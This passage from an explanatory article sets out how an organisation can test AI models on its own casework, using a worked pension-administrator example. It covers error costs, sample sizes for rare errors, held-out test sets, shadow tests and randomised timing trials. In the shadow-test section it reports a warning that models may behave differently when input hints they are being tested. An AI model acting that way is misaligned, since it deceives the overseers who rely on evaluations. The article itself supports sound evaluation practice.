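| Minutes per case | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Saved on drafting | 12 | 10 |
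| Spent on checking | 4 | 4 |
| Share of cases with an undetected error | 1% | 0.3% |
| Average cost of those errors | 6 | 1.8 |
| Net gain | 2 | 4.2 |

Model A has the higher score on a public benchmark and saves more time on each draft, but model B is worth more than twice as much to the administrator. The net gain is

*s* − *c* − *e* × *L*,

where *s* is the time saved, *c* the time spent checking, *e* the rate of undetected errors and *L* the cost of one.

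Model A would be better than B if *L*, the time lost to each undetected error, were below 2 / 0.007 ≈ 286 minutes, as it might be if a short apology were enough. A would also be better if clerks caught enough of its errors. Its undetected error rate would have to fall below about 0.63% if the check still took 4 minutes, or below 0.3% if it took 6. With the original check, model A does more harm than good when an undetected error takes up over 800 minutes, and model B does when it takes up over 2,000.

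Some errors need a fixed limit rather than being weighed against time saved. If a wrong deadline could make a member lose their pension, the administrator should first set a maximum rate for that error, then compare time savings only among models that stay below it.

### Testing on recent cases

The test cases should be a random sample of recent work, because staff who pick cases from memory tend to pick unusual ones. Recent, unpublished cases also carry little risk of contamination. The model should get the same instructions, files and tools that it would have in use. Experts should then grade its answers mixed with the replies that staff sent, without knowing which are which. The staff replies are included because human work doesn't always pass either, as METR found with code that projects had already merged. If a second model does the grading, the international network advises checking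 its grades against human ones on a representative sample.

Such a test shows how good the output is on typical cases and which candidate does best. It can't show how much time staff would save or how many errors they would catch. It may also overstate the model's performance, because closed files often contain facts that a clerk had to ask for and that would be missing from a new case.

One attempt per case isn't enough, because a model can give different answers to the same request. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 identical instructions 20 times. The task, taken from a 2016 competition for statisticians, was to write a program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 partly simulated datasets. Three of the programs did not run. Five ran but gave badly wrong estimates, two of them with a typical error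 of more than 100 billion standard deviations. Eight did about as well as the middle-ranking human entries. Someone who tried the model once would therefore have had a 40% chance of getting a respectable program and the same chance of getting a useless one.

The study covers one task and one model, which newer models have since replaced, so these rates don't carry over to other work. The largest failures are the easiest to notice. The smallest of the five failures had a typical error of about 3 standard deviations, which is still very large, but a hurried analyst might miss it.

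Repeated runs also show whether a model fails on the same cases each time or at random. Suppose two models each get 90% of answers right. One always fails on the same tenth of the cases, so staff can learn to handle those themselves. The other fails at random, so staff can't know which cases to take over. But running it twice and comparing the answers would expose many of its errors, since both runs would be wrong on only 1% of cases.

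### How many cases does a rare error need?

If a model makes a certain error at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a rate of 1% and 300 cases, that is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. Finding no errors in 300 cases therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 1%. This upper limit is approximately 3 / *n*.

| Cases without an error | Rates ruled out |
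|---|---|
| 30 | Above about 10% |
| 100 | Above about 3% |
| 300 | Above about 1% |
| 1,000 | Above about 0.3% |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% |

If model B handles 300 of the pension administrator's cases without an undetected error, its true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1%, which would reduce its net gain from 6 minutes per case to nothing. The administrator would need to test each model on about 2,000 cases to have an 80% chance of showing that B's error rate is lower than A's.

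The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and that the graders find every error. Sixty cases run five times each are not 300 independent cases, and neither are 300 letters about the same rule change. If graders notice only half the errors, finding none in 300 cases rules out only error rates above about 2%.

An organisation that suspects a model handles certain cases badly can save effort by testing more of those cases. Suppose that 2% of the letters concern divorces and the model gets half of those wrong but makes no other errors, so its overall error rate is 1%. A random sample of 300 letters would contain about six on divorces, too few to show the problem as clearly as a separate sample of 60 divorce letters would. To estimate the overall error rate, the administrator has to give the divorce sample a weight of 2%. This method doesn't help with problems that nobody has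 thought of.

### Tuning to one's own test

Most organisations will adjust the instructions they give a model until it does well on their test cases. Some of that improvement will be luck, as it is when a developer publishes the best of many results. If an organisation tries 20 sets of instructions on 100 cases, and the true success rate is 80% with all of them, the best score could easily be several points too high. The same instructions would score about 80% on fresh cases. Bean and colleagues describe the same effect in public benchmarks, where repeated use gradually favours methods that suit the particular test.

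The remedy is to tune on one set of cases and report results on another. The international network considers failing to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes in getting the best out of a model. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five cases for first experiments, 70–80% of the cases for tuning, and 20–30% for the final test, with the test cases kept unseen until then.

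That split suits a large benchmark better than a firm worried about rare errors. With 300 cases, it leaves 60 to 90 for the final test. Even if the model makes no errors on those, the firm can rule out only error rates above 3% to 5%. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets matters more. Such a firm could tune on 50 cases and keep 250 for the final test. If it changes the instructions after seeing the final results, it needs new cases for the next final test. Unlike the makers of a public benchmark, it gets new cases every week.

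### Running the model beside existing work

The next step, which engineers often call a shadow test, is to run the model on live cases while staff do the work as usual. Nobody acts on the model's output, so its mistakes pose no risk to customers. The test shows how well the model handles the real mix of cases, including incomplete ones, and how often it is slow, unavailable or unable to open a file. The network also warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests they are being tested, and live cases seldom contain such hints.

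When the model and the clerk disagree, an expert has to decide which answer is right, because using the clerk's answers as the standard would mark the model wrong even when the clerk made the mistake. The expert should also review some cases where the two answers match, since both can be wrong.

A shadow test can't measure usefulness, because clerks don't use the model's drafts. The test therefore can't measure how much time they would spend checking the drafts or how many errors they would miss. It also works poorly for conversations. If a model is supposed to question a customer, the customer's answers depend on what it asks, and a transcript of the clerk's conversation only contains answers to the clerk's questions.

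### Comparing work with and without the model

To measure usefulness, the organisation has to let staff use the model on some cases and not on others. Staff should list the cases before they are randomly assigned, so that they can't keep the easy ones for the model. The organisation should time each case until the finished work is sent out, and graders should judge that work without knowing how staff produced it. Clinical and legal trials use the same basic design. Asking staff how much time they saved is no substitute, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

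Time savings need far fewer cases than rare errors do. If the time per case has a standard deviation of 8 minutes, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* minutes is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 8² / *d*² ≈ 1,000 / *d*².

Once checking time is counted, model B saves the pension administrator 6 minutes per case. About 28 cases with the model and 28 without would be enough to detect that saving. Detecting the 2-minute difference between models A and B would take about 250 cases with each.

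A trial that measures only time is therefore dangerous. The administrator would choose A because it saves 8 minutes and B saves only 6, although B is better once errors are counted. Most errors missed at first are discovered later, through complaints or audits, so someone has to follow up the cases for months. A short trial also can't show whether clerks will check less carefully once they trust the model, or lose the skill to write a difficult letter themselves.

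### After a model changes

A test result applies only to the model, instructions and tools that were tested. Developers often replace models, and the network notes that the same model may have materially different abilities on different hosts. It therefore advises recording the model version, the provider and all settings with every test.

After each change, the organisation can rerun a fixed set of old cases to check whether anything has got worse. It also needs to sample new cases regularly, because the work can change while the model stays the same, for instance when a new pension law brings questions that no old case covers. With a small sample, rare errors take longer to find. If an expert reviews 20 cases a week and the model makes a serious error in 1% of them, the expert will see one about every five weeks.

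### Official guidance

Public bodies have published guidance on parts of this procedure. The network's document, completed in July 2026, is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, and it doesn't cover how to build new ones. Organisations that deploy AI are among the main intended readers of NIST's January draft on automated benchmarks.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) comes closest to answering this question. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft, which was open for comment until 6 October, gives a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives and includes a worked example. A commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights welcomes starting from objectives, because organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that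 they assessed the right risk. In November, NIST released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", and uplift is the difference that AI makes to what people can do.

### Can a small organisation afford this?

Such tests are worthwhile for organisations with enough work of the same kind, even if they are not large. If an expert needs 10 minutes to grade a case, 300 cases take 50 hours for each model. At a net gain of 4.2 minutes per case, the pension administrator would recover that time after about 714 cases. With 10,000 cases a year, that takes less than a month. With 200 a year, it takes about three and a half years, and the model will probably be obsolete by then.

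The network acknowledges that evaluators may have to set priorities but doesn't say what should come first. NIST suggests that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. They are cheap, but they don't measure how long a small firm's staff will spend on checking. A better use of a few days is to list the unacceptable errors, grade 30 recent cases, and then time 30 cases with the model and 30 without.

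This version would probably detect a saving as large as model B's 6 minutes, but it reveals almost nothing about rare errors, because 30 cases without an error rule out only error rates above about 10%. It also can't show which of two good models is better. Because the only grader knows which answers came from the model, wishful thinking could affect the grades. The firm would still have to check every output, and should use the model only where mistakes are easy to notice and undo.

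Firms with similar work could share the cost of a larger test, if they can pool cases without exposing customers' data. NIST has started something like this for a few fields. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, outside experts can contribute datasets that developers never see, and NIST will run leading models on them and report how they compare. The programme began in the summer of 2026 by testing models that process both images and text in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. NIST cautioned against assuming that the early results predict performance across all real-world applications.
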